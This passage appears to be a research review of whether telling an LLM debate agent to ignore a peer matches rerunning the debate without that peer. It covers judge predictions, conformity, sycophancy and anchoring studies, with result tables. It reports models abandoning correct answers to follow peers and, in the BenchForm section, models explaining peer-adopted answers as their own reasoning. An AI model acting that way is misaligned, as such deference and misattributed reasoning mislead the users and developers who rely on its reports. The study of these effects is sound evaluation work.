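The instruction is a useful substitute for the rerun only if the limits are narrow enough. When a strong agent left teams of three to five, the limits ran from −7.15 to 9.00 points, while the rerun lowered the majority's accuracy by about 4 points on average. If a developer used the instruction and found a 4-point drop, the rerun could plausibly show anything from a 3-point gain to a 13-point drop. The limits were narrower when the weak agent was removed, at −3.75 to 4.38 points, but the effects were usually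 small too.

Rerunning the debate without the peer doesn't always give the same result either, so some of the disagreement must come from random variation, and even a perfect instruction couldn't match every rerun. Comparing two independent reruns would show how much agreement is possible, but Cui and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Asking a judge to predict the result

There appears to be no published test of the original IntrospecLOO prompt on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models are generally better at following instructions, so they might do better than GPT-3.5 and Baichuan did. The nearest recent evidence is from Lu and colleagues, who showed a separate model a record of the team's work and asked it to predict whether the team would still have succeeded without certain agents. This is a different test, because the agents themselves never answered again.

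Their main test was PlanCraft, in which a team has to make a target item from the video game Minecraft. The team had five agents with different jobs and tools, all running on GPT-5.4. For example, one could only look up recipes, while another could also move and smelt items. The judge saw the task and every agent's transcript, with each agent labeled as active or removed, and then answered yes or no on whether the active agents would succeed on their own.

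Lu and colleagues also ran the team with those agents actually absent, for every possible combination of agents and four ways of organizing the team. In independent teams, the agents don't communicate. In decentralized teams, they all share their findings with each other, which is the closest of the four to a debate. Centralized teams have a coordinator that assigns the work, and hybrid teams have a coordinator but also let agents communicate directly.

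The judges' predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of individual PlanCraft cases, while coin flips would be wrong about 50% of the time. In most of the errors, the judge predicted that the smaller team would succeed, but it failed.

The next table shows how well the judges predicted the success rate of each combination of agents. The first number in each cell is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as giving every combination the average success rate, and negative for worse predictions. The second number is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the combinations in the right order.

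| Type of team | GPT-5.4 as judge | GPT-5-mini as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −17.90 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.47 | −0.77 / 0.43 | −1.05 / 0.47 |
| Decentralized | −10.21 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.72 | −1.12 / 0.56 | −2.03 / 0.52 |
| Centralized | −39.48 / 0.67 | −15.61 / 0.74 | −21.46 / 0.69 | −11.93 / 0.80 |
| Hybrid | −7.79 / −0.06 | −2.16 / −0.08 | −2.16 / 0.01 | −0.99 / 0.14 |

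A judge can have a good rank correlation and a terrible R². Suppose three combinations succeed 10%, 12% and 14% of the time, and the judge predicts 50%, 52% and 54%. The order is right, so the rank correlation is 1, but R² is −599. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with the centralized teams. The judges had some idea of which combinations were better but greatly overestimated how often they would succeed.

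On PlanCraft, GPT-5-mini did well on the decentralized teams, with an R² of 0.78 and a rank correlation of 0.72. It ranked the combinations almost as well as another rerun would have, because when Lu and colleagues repeated the real removals, the rank correlation between repeats was only 0.76 to 0.86. On the other three tests, its rank correlations for decentralized teams were still 0.76 to 0.84, but its R² was much lower, at −1.10 for office tasks, 0.22 for research questions and 0.30 for programming.

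GPT-5.4, a more capable judge, had a lower R² than GPT-5-mini in all four kinds of PlanCraft team and overestimated success by more. Lu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5-mini a detailed rubric, having it critique and revise its prediction, and taking a majority vote of three predictions, but none of these consistently helped. In centralized and hybrid teams, the modified judges overestimated the average success rate by 43 to 47 percentage points, when the true averages were 11 to 15%.

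The programming results suggest one reason why judges overestimate success. Only one agent, the Coder, could write to the team's solution, so any team without it was certain to fail. When the agents worked independently, the judges estimated success rates of 0 to 10% for teams without a Coder. When the agents communicated, those estimates rose substantially, although the true rate was still zero. Perhaps the other agents' transcripts now discussed the Coder's program, which made it look as if they could have succeeded without the Coder. If so, relayed influence affected the judges, and an agent told to disregard a peer would face the same difficulty.

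Otherwise, we can infer little about the original prompt from these results. The judge had to predict what several agents would do over many steps, including whether they would find another way to get the work done. An agent told to disregard a peer's answer only has to produce its own. It could do that well even if it were bad at predicting whether a team would succeed, and a good judge might still be unable to keep a peer's answer out of its own reasoning. Lu and colleagues treat both methods as forms of introspective removal, but poor results for one don't show that the other fails.

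The judge is, however, much cheaper than real removals. For one run of all four kinds of team on PlanCraft, leave-one-out scores cost about $213 with real removals and $3.24 with a judge. For the research questions, the figures were $1,857 and $4.66. At those prices, a developer might accept a fairly rough ranking from the judge.

But the judge's rougher ranking can lead to worse decisions. Lu and colleagues removed the agent that each method ranked as best to drop. The team did as well or better in 12 of 16 settings when the ranking came from real removals, but did worse in 11 of 16 when it came from the judge. In teams built on other models, the two methods generally produced similar removal orders, so the judge may be adequate for some teams. A developer would need to do some real removals to find out which ones.

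Judges also perform poorly at the related task of finding which step in a record caused a team to fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark in which judges identified the right step about 14% of the time.

### Removing the message without rerunning everything

A developer who can't rerun the whole debate has options besides an instruction or a judge. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a method that changes one step and reruns only what comes after it, using the same agent that produced the original. The method repeats this many times and reports a range of outcomes, because a single rerun could differ from the original by chance. *Introspecter* applies the same idea to debates, changing an agent's state partway through and simulating the rest of the discussion.

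*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a version for teams called C3, which keeps the conversation before a chosen message fixed, samples alternative messages from the same agent, and compares the results. This measures the value of the message relative to others the agent might have written. A developer would still need to remove the agent to measure the value of including it at all.

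Removing a peer's messages later in the debate leaves less to rerun. Deleting a peer's final message requires only one new reply from each agent that read it, which is about as much new text as IntrospecLOO produces. Removing the peer from the first round saves much less, because almost everything that follows has to be regenerated.

An even cheaper approach is to leave the agent's answer as it is and measure how much its probability depends on the peer's message. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) does this by deleting one component of the context and calculating

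score = average log p(token | full context) − average log p(token | context without the component)

where the averages cover all the tokens of the original response. A high score means the response becomes much less likely once the component is gone. The model only has to process the existing text again and doesn't write anything new, so no randomness comes from sampling a fresh answer. The developer does need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict.

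Applied to a debate, this method would remove the peer's message from the input, so the agent wouldn't have to ignore it. But if other agents had repeated the peer's argument, the response could still be likely without the original message, which would make the score low. Even a high score wouldn't show what the agent would have answered without the message.

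## How do sycophancy and conformity affect the attempt to ignore a peer?

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the instruction to ignore a peer barely changed the accuracy of some weak agents but lowered the accuracy of one strong agent, Agent 2, far more than the rerun did. Deference could explain both results. An agent may keep an answer it adopted to agree with its peers, or it may move away from a peer's answer because the instruction makes that answer look wrong.

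### Keeping an answer adopted to agree

Suppose an agent first answers A, reads that its three peers all picked D, and switches to D. The developer then tells it to disregard Agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 still outnumber it, and its own last answer was also D. The instruction fails if the agent would have stayed with A against only those two peers but now keeps D because it has already endorsed that answer.

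Weng and colleagues published an early systematic study of this kind of deference in 2025. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and they tested 11 models on it under five protocols:

- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** six other agents give the right answer first.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the six agents all give the same wrong answer first.
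- **Trust:** the six agents are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last one.
- **Doubt:** the six agents are wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last one.

Nobody tells the model which answers were right. The table shows how often the largest model in each family got a question wrong after answering it correctly on its own.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
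| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues then took 514 cases in which the other agents had changed a model's answer, and asked the model why it had chosen that answer and what it would choose if asked again. Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of its 254 cases, and it would have changed its answer in 151. Qwen2-72B's explanations acknowledged it in only 7 of 260 cases, and it would have changed its answer in 32. These questions didn't tell the models to ignore the other agents, so they don't test whether such an instruction works. But if a model attributes an adopted answer to its own reasoning, an instruction to ignore a peer gives it little reason to drop that answer.

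Asking for more thought can also increase errors. A prompt to double-check answers lowered Llama3-70B's error rate under the Trust protocol from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. According to Weng and colleagues, Qwen2-72B tended to abandon its original answer on reflection and adopt the majority's. The word "rethink" in Cui and colleagues' prompt could have the same effect on some models.

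### Does the instruction imply that the peer is wrong?

People often tell someone to disregard a message because it contains a mistake. A model that defers to its user may therefore take "ignore Agent 3" as a hint that Agent 3 is wrong. If the model would have picked D on its own, and Agent 3 also picked D, the hint might lead the model to pick a different answer. That would be overcorrection, because a reference run without Agent 3 would not include the hint. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect.

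The closest evidence comes from the Doubt protocol, in which the other agents give the right answer in the last round. A model that was right on its own already has the same answer, so ignoring them would leave its answer unchanged. Yet the five models in the table abandoned an average of 47.2% of these correct answers, and a smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, abandoned 91.2%. Llama3.1-70B abandoned only 9.2% of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance but 73.5% under Doubt. So a model can be very good at resisting wrong peers and still base its answer on what its peers say, by choosing a different one.

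The Doubt protocol differs from an instruction to disregard a peer, though, because the model has to infer from earlier rounds that its peers are unreliable. Those rounds also fill its context with wrong answers, and the model may continue that pattern. Comparing Doubt with Raw can't show whether it does, because Raw has neither the earlier rounds nor the peers' final answers.

Cui and colleagues' results are mixed. Agent 2's large loss of accuracy fits the hypothesis, since an agent that avoided a strong peer's answers would usually avoid right answers. But in the three-agent math debates, Agent 2 became more accurate when instructed to disregard its strong peer.

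A better test would use questions on which the agent and one peer independently reached the same answer. If the agent takes an instruction to ignore a peer as evidence that the peer is wrong, it should abandon its answer more often when told to ignore the peer who agrees with it than when told to ignore one who disagrees. Telling the agent that the developer picked the peer at random should shrink this difference.

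### Resistance and receptivity

Weng and colleagues acknowledged that following correct peers can be useful, but judged their fixes by how much conformity fell. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the downside of those fixes. They tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. A new prompt then repeated the question and added answers from four peers, all of which contradicted the model's first answer.

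When the model had answered a question correctly on its own, the peers gave a wrong answer. Resistance is the share of these questions on which the model kept its correct answer. When the model had answered incorrectly on its own, the peers gave the right answer, and Receptivity is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the peers' answer.

With no special instruction, Resistance was 74.9% and Receptivity 59.6% on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. They were 41.1% and 70.0% on the difficult science questions of GPQA, and 17.8% and 94.3% on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Models deferred most when they had no way to check an answer themselves. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, switched to the wrong peers' answer on only 3.4% of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly alone, but even it switched on 43.8% of such SimpleQA questions.

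This also changes Weng and colleagues' conclusion from BenchForm that larger models are more independent. In their tests, the 7B version of Qwen2 stayed right under both Trust and Doubt on 19.6% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 57.6% for the 72B version. But Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity across their models. Accuracy predicted conformity much better, with a correlation of −0.92 across the 57 MMLU subjects.

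They then added instructions meant to reduce conformity. Among those that didn't ask the model to reason first, every instruction that clearly raised Resistance on MMLU also lowered Receptivity. On a graph of the two measures, these instructions and the version with no instruction fell close to a single downward line. Lower Receptivity is a problem for a team of agents because they stop correcting each other. But a model that completely ignored its peers would have a Resistance of 100% and a Receptivity of 0%, so both changes are in the right direction for a disregard instruction, and its success depends on how large they are.

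One prompt comes close to a disregard instruction. It tells the model to focus on the question and "ignore how the other assistants framed their answers". The table shows the MMLU results and the share of the peers' effect that each prompt removed.

| Added instruction | Resistance | Receptivity | Wrong peers' effect removed | Right peers' effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
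| Ignore how the others framed their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% | 20% | 10% |
| Be an independent expert and don't defer | 79.4% | 50.1% | 18% | 16% |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | 82.8% | 44.3% | 31% | 26% |
| Change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 20% | 18% |
| Perfect ignoring | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The "ignore" prompt removed only 10 to 20% of the peers' effect on MMLU, 7 to 8% on GPQA, and about 2% or less on SimpleQA. But the prompt refers to how the peers framed their answers, so a model could easily read it as not applying to the answers themselves. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas an agent in a debate can usually reason first.

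The shares may also be slightly too low, because they assume that only the peers' answers caused the models to change theirs. Hussain and Nielbo did not include a control condition that added text of similar length without a peer's answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) criticizes several earlier studies of debate for the same omission. But most of the changes must have come from the peers, because the models switched to the option the peers had named in 84% of the cases where they abandoned a correct MMLU answer.

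The same experiments suggest that ignoring one peer in a group may have little effect. Models adopted a single wrong peer's answer on 11.2% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone. With four wrong peers, the rate was 22.8%. If the second, third and fourth peers each add the same amount, completely ignoring one of the four would lower the rate by only about 4 percentage points.

### Why stubbornness isn't independence

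In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, the model got the instruction before it had responded to its peers, whereas an agent in IntrospecLOO gets it after a whole debate. Suppose that agent switched to a peer's answer on 30 out of 100 questions and would have kept its original answer on all 30 if the peer had been absent. If the instruction only makes the agent stubborn, the agent will resist any new pressure but also keep all 30 adopted answers, so the instruction will have removed none of the peer's influence.

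High Resistance and low Receptivity don't prove independence either. A model that always avoids its peers' answer will usually keep its own correct answer when they are wrong, and will never switch to theirs when they are right. It would score close to 100% on Resistance and 0% on Receptivity, almost the same as a model that ignored its peers completely. To tell the two models apart, a developer needs cases in which the peers agree with the model's solo answer, as in the last round of the Doubt protocol. The avoiding model would change its answer in those cases, while the independent model would keep it.

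Telling a model to be stubborn may not even make it more stubborn. In *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), five GPT-4o-mini agents revised their answers after seeing each other's. On difficult multiple-choice questions, they changed 55% of their answers with or without the system prompt "Please be stubborn". The way the prompt presented the peers mattered much more. The agents changed 63% of their answers when it described the peers as having graduate degrees, included their reasons and listed the disagreeing peers first, but 36% when it described them as having high school diplomas, gave no reasons and listed the agreeing peers first. So a developer may be able to weaken a peer's influence more by changing how its message appears in the context than by asking the agent to resist it.

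### Group labels and naming a peer

An instruction to disregard Agent 3 also sets Agent 3 apart from the others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that even a meaningless division between agents can change their influence. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, showing each model the same wrong answer from seven peers. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model switched from its own answer to theirs.

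Conformity was 13.3% when the peers had no group labels. It averaged 16.7% when the prompt put the peers in the model's own group and 7.6% when they were in another group. The groups were humans and AI systems, different model families, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Of the labels that put the peers in another group, the colours reduced conformity the most, to 4.2%. With a human majority, conformity was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

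If naming a peer has a similar effect, the agent might give that peer's answer less weight, which could be mistaken for ignoring it as instructed. Soffer and colleagues show how the two differ in an experiment where one peer gave the right answer and the majority gave a wrong one. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.7% without the correct peer and 21.4% when that peer came from the other group. The outsider's correct answer pushed models further towards the wrong answer, whereas ignoring it would have left conformity unchanged.

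Something similar could happen in a debate. Suppose David disagrees with Alex and Chris, and the prompt tells Bob to disregard David. The instruction might make Bob agree more with Alex and Chris than if David had never taken part. David would then still be influencing Bob, even though Bob appears to reject him. This is speculative, because Soffer and colleagues used explicit group labels and never told a model to ignore anyone.

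These effects were much weaker when models reasoned step by step. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7%, and on average the group labels no longer significantly changed how often models followed a unanimous majority. The correct outsider no longer had a significant effect on an in-group majority either. An agent that writes out its reasoning may therefore react less to how an instruction singles out a peer.

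Labels that describe a peer's expertise also matter. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini changed 72% of its answers to difficult science questions when the prompt labeled a disagreeing peer an expert in the subject, and 46% when it labeled the peer an expert in something else. If an instruction to ignore the peer removed a fixed share of the peer's influence, more would remain when the peer was labeled an expert in the subject. A test with unlabeled peers therefore may not predict how well the instruction works in a team whose agents have titles such as "Senior Physicist".

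### Telling agents to rederive the answer first

To protect an agent's own reasoning, some debate prompts tell it to work through the problem before considering its peers' replies. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prompt in a system called DEAR. From the second round on, the prompt contains the question, the agent's previous reply and its peers' replies, followed by the instruction "BEFORE reading peers, rederive the key steps independently." The agent should then read the peers' replies and consider only objections that identify a specific error.

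A language model can't literally follow an instruction to ignore its peers' replies, because it has already processed them by the time it starts to write. The instruction can change only the order in which the model writes things.

The agents also do not always write things in the requested order. Wu and colleagues print an example debate about a physics question, with five replies from agents that had their peers' text. The reasoning in all five starts with "Scanning peer" or "Scanning peers". One agent started by rechecking its own work, but in that round the system had left out its peers' replies. The printed reasoning may be condensed, but nothing in it shows that the other agents derived the answer before turning to their peers.

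In DEAR, agents that get no peer replies in a round receive a separate prompt to find the step they are least certain of and derive it again. The peers' messages are absent from these agents' input, but each agent's own previous reply is still there.

On grade-school math, DEAR agents that were right but in the minority switched to a wrong majority's answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% in an ordinary debate. Agents that were wrong switched to a correct majority's answer 84.2% of the time, compared with 65.2%. These results don't show how much the rederive-first prompt contributed, because DEAR also has two trained controllers, one that chooses which peers each agent reads and another that adjusts how randomly each agent picks its words.

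Hussain and Nielbo tested a similar prompt without these additions. They showed the model its peers' answers, then asked it to work through the question step by step before deciding. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as math and physics, Resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and Receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On subjects that depend on memory, neither changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that deriving an answer gives the model its own evidence, which helps it judge whether its peers are right.

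These figures are hard to interpret as measures of a peer's influence, though, because the models gave their solo answers immediately, without reasoning. Given time to reason, a model could solve some of the questions it had got wrong, and this would count as Receptivity even if the peers had no effect. A fair comparison would have the model reason through the question with no peers in the prompt.

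Rederive-first prompts also differ from disregard instructions in purpose and timing. They are meant to help an agent use its peers' answers well, so the agent is free to change its own answer afterwards. They apply each time the agent reads its peers' answers, rather than once at the end of a debate.

Collecting an agent's answer before its peers' messages enter the context is a more reliable way to get an independent derivation. Hussain and Nielbo recommend this order, as do Soffer and colleagues, and the opening round of an ordinary debate already follows it. But the opening answer doesn't show what the agent would have concluded after discussing the question with everyone except the named peer. To find that out, a developer could show the other agents' messages to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the peer's messages, as long as the other agents don't repeat what the peer said.

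### Pressure and persuasion

An agent can adopt a peer's answer because of social pressure or because the peer gave a good argument. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard made a similar distinction between normative influence, which comes from wanting to meet others' expectations, and informational influence, which comes from treating what others say as evidence. Hao and colleagues draw a parallel to this distinction when they compare how agents respond to their peers' positions and to their peers' reasoning, but they warn that the two kinds of message also differ in length and other ways.

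Pressure from peers is hard to separate in practice from the evidence their answers provide. Agreement among four peers exerts pressure, but it is also evidence, because independent agents are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a particular wrong one. The colour labels in Soffer and colleagues' experiments show influence unrelated to merit more clearly, since belonging to Group Green gives no information about who is right.

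Peers are more influential when they give reasons. On factual questions, Cho and colleagues found that agents changed 30% of their answers when the prompt included the peers' reasons and 21 to 22% when it didn't. On questions of opinion, the reasons made little difference. But an agent that changes its answer after reading a reason isn't always responding to the reason's quality. In one of Hussain and Nielbo's conditions, each wrong peer added that its answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". This empty justification raised conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 24.9%. A claim to be absolutely certain lowered it to 18.6%.

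A disregard instruction is meant to remove both kinds of influence, so it is more demanding than an instruction to resist pressure. In the cube debate, Agent 3 could have supplied the key step, that the corner total is the product of three sums. Agent 1 can verify this step. If the prompt then tells Agent 1 to think independently and follow its peers only for a specific reason, as one of Hussain and Nielbo's prompts does, Agent 1 should stay with D, because the step is such a reason. But without Agent 3, Agent 1 might never have found the step and might still have answered A, so its answer can depend entirely on Agent 3 even if it resists social pressure perfectly.

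## Does anchoring survive an instruction to ignore the anchor?

A number in a peer's message can pull an agent's estimate even if the agent never defers to anyone. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, describe the best-known demonstration of this effect in people. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. The number came from a wheel, so there was no one's opinion to defer to.

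### The anchoring index

To measure anchoring, researchers show a model a low number in some runs and a high one in others. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a log anchoring index:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose a model estimates 80 after an anchor of 50, and 120 after an anchor of 200. The index is ln(120/80) / ln(200/50) = ln(1.5) / ln(4), or about 0.29. An index of 0 means both anchors led to the same estimate, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the anchors. A negative index means the higher anchor led to the lower estimate. Some researchers use plain differences instead of logarithms, which gives 40/150, or about 0.27, here.

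If an instruction to ignore the anchor changed these estimates to 90 and 110, the index would fall to 0.14, about half its earlier value. But the index only compares one anchor with another. If the model estimated 70 after either anchor and would have estimated 100 with no anchor, the index would be 0 even though both anchors had lowered the estimate by 30. A developer therefore also needs to run the model without an anchor.

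How much a model anchors depends heavily on what it knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using an index of this kind. The median index was 0.000 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. The figure for people is about 0.49. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

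Bose's results also suggest that anchoring and deference are separate in language models. When the prompt named Asch's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed a unanimous wrong group 83% of the time. A sentence describing the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others eliminated this conformity. The same sentence only reduced the anchoring index on invented quantities from 0.95 to 0.90. So a prompt that stops an agent from conforming to its peers may do very little to reduce the influence of the numbers in their messages.

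Jhang's prompt said that an unrelated random-number generator had produced the anchor, which was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had an index of about 0.95. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The questions were about real facts, so the stronger models may have known many of the answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also found that anchoring varied substantially across six open-source models, though most effects were in the expected direction.

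### The 2024 test of an "ignore" prompt

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could ignore an anchor when told to. Both models are now old, but the anchors were predictions by named people, so the test is unusually close to telling a model to ignore another agent's answer.

The questions came from a forecasting game called Play the Future (PTF). One asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 PM on the day of a beer festival. The prompt gave 68°F as the temperature at the same time the previous Sunday, followed by one of two predictions, either 60°F from "Tom from PTF" or 76°F from "Sally from PTF". Lou and Sun asked each question 30 times with each prediction. They had 62 questions but tried to reduce anchoring only on the 12 with predictions like these, where it was strongest.

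In the "ignore" prompt, Lou and Sun wrote that the hint contained an answer from a PTF expert and told the model to ignore it. Three other strategies were to reason step by step, to state general principles before answering, and to reflect on the answer and correct it. For each strategy, the table shows the difference between the model's average answers under the two predictions, divided by the difference between the predictions. The values are averages over the 12 questions, calculated from their published results.

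| Strategy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the strategies helped much, and the "ignore" prompt didn't help at all. On one question, apparently the one about Ottawa, GPT-4's answers were 12.7 degrees apart without the instruction and 13.9 with it. The prompt called the source an expert, which may have made the instruction less effective, since such labels can make models give a peer more weight.

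The one strategy that did better was to include both predictions. On eight of the 12 questions, the answer with both was close to the answer with neither prediction. For example, GPT-4 answered 68°F to the Ottawa question with neither and 68.5°F with both. On all eight, one prediction was above the answer with neither and the other was below it. On the other four, both predictions pulled the answer in the same direction. On one of these, GPT-4 answered 6 with neither and 10 with both.

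This suggests that the two pulls cancelled out, not that GPT-4 ignored either number. A developer could try the same thing in a debate by adding an invented peer whose answer pulls the agent in the opposite direction from the real peer's. But choosing the right number requires knowing roughly what the agent would have said without the real peer, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

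### A warning to disregard earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a more forceful instruction on a newer model. They studied language models that grade other models' work on a scale from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt included metadata that labeled the work a revision and gave its previous score. The experimenters had drawn that score at random, always below 4, without telling the model. Seven of the eight models gave lower average grades when the metadata was present.

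They then added a warning to disregard any earlier scores, attempt numbers or revision metadata, ending "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." They tested the warning on GPT-4.1 with a single summary, and separately on a task where the model sorts a company's marketing messages into three categories. In the sorting task, the metadata included a wrong category as the earlier verdict. An older classifier had sorted 219 of the messages correctly and 222 incorrectly.

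| What the metadata changed | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade for the summary | −0.43 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy on messages the older classifier got right | −7.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Answers matching the planted wrong category, same messages | +7.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Corrections of messages the older classifier got wrong | −10.4 points | −7.2 points |

The warning didn't reduce the metadata's effect on the summary's grade. Without the warning, the metadata lowered the average grade from 4.25 to 3.82, or 0.43 points. With the warning, it lowered the grade from 4.50 to 4.04, or 0.46 points. The reference run needs the same warning because the warning raised the grade even without the metadata. A developer who compared the 4.04 with the grade from a reference run without the warning, 4.25, would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed about half of the effect.

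Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27 points. The warning reduced that effect to almost exactly zero, so an anchoring index would have shown complete success even though the grade was still nearly half a point too low. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to the statement that the work was a revision, which suggests that someone had rejected an earlier version. The metadata always included both that statement and a score, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

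The warning worked much better on the sorting task. Among messages that GPT-4.1 classified correctly without the metadata, the warning cut the share that switched to the planted wrong category from 10.2% to 4.3%. With the warning, the estimated overall loss in accuracy was zero, give or take about five points. On messages the older classifier had got wrong, the metadata led GPT-4.1 to correct fewer errors, and the warning reversed only about 30% of that drop. These messages were probably harder, since GPT-4.1 corrected only 22% of them even without the metadata or the warning. An instruction to ignore an earlier verdict may be least effective when the model has little basis for reaching its own.

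### Restating the numbers and reasoning longer

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested another approach, telling the model to restate every number before answering. Seven models made five management decisions without an anchor, with an anchor, and with both an anchor and the instruction to restate. The anchoring score, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.163, and restating the numbers lowered it by 0.015. On an 11-point answer scale, that would reduce a 1.6-point shift by 0.15 points.

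The reduction in anchoring appeared on all five decisions and in five of the seven models, but it wasn't statistically significant across the decisions (p = 0.057). Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring either. Restating the anchor is different from ignoring it, and puts another copy of it in the context. If a prompt to restate the anchor helps at all, it may be because the model identifies the number as something to evaluate.

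### Setting aside a known outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Jhang tested models for it with 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes. In the reference run, the model estimated an outcome's probability without knowing the result. In two other versions, Jhang revealed that the outcome had occurred and asked the model to reconstruct its earlier prediction. Only one of these included an instruction to set the outcome aside, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that instruction.

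Dropping the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high reasoning setting. This is the expected direction if knowing the outcome had inflated the estimates and the instruction reduced that effect. But both differences are smaller than 5 points, which Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

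The instruction looks worse when its results are compared with the reference run, in which the same models made predictions without the outcome. With the instruction, the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (on both its low and high settings) fell below those predictions. Flash on the high setting was 3.97 points below. It would still have been about 3.1 points below without the instruction, so there was no inflation to correct, and the instruction moved the estimate slightly further from the reference.

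This looks like overcorrection, but most of the gap was present without the instruction. Jhang doesn't identify the cause of the gap. Possible explanations include the wording of the reconstruction question, noise in the original predictions, and models having seen these public test items in training. The gap also depended on the answer format. When Flash gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its average went from 4.0 points below the reference to 0.5 points above.

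### Is it irrational to use the only number available?

Bose objects to calling all of this bias. If a question is about an invented commodity and the prompt contains one number, that number is the only evidence about the answer, so using it may be rational. The same argument applies to Lou and Sun's questions, since Sally's prediction is some evidence about Sunday's temperature. Kapetanovic and colleagues also note that people's ratings can benefit from seeing earlier scores when individual ratings are noisy. The earlier scores in their experiment were random, but GPT-4.1 had no information that would show this.

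An instruction to ignore a number rules out rational uses of it too. A court may tell jurors to disregard a confession that is probably true, and a juror who relies on it anyway hasn't followed the instruction, however sensible the inference. The reference run likewise doesn't contain the peer's number, so an agent that follows the instruction has to answer without it, even if its answer is worse. GPT-4 continued to track Tom's and Sally's predictions after being told to ignore them, so it didn't follow the instruction, regardless of how good those predictions were.

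The objection is still a good reason not to infer too much from ordinary anchoring tests. Bose measured an index of 0.90 to 1.01 for gpt-oss-120B without telling the model to ignore the number. The model might have ignored it if told to, so the high index isn't evidence that the instruction would fail.

Questions about invented quantities also make a poor reference run, because with no number in the prompt, a model might guess anything from a few units to several million. A developer would then need many runs to measure any remaining influence. Bose suggests that questions the model knows something about would help separate bias from rational use of the anchor. Such questions are also closer to the ones developers would give to a group of agents, since debate is of little use if every agent already knows the answer or none has any idea.

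### From an anchor to a peer's answer

These results apply most directly when agents debate a quantity, such as a price or a probability. Lou and Sun's test also had a named source, and the instruction failed there. The sorting task is a closer match for multiple-choice questions. A model can't move halfway from A to D, so any remaining influence appears as a change in how often it picks D. GPT-4.1's results on that task are more encouraging, but they come from one model and one company's messages.

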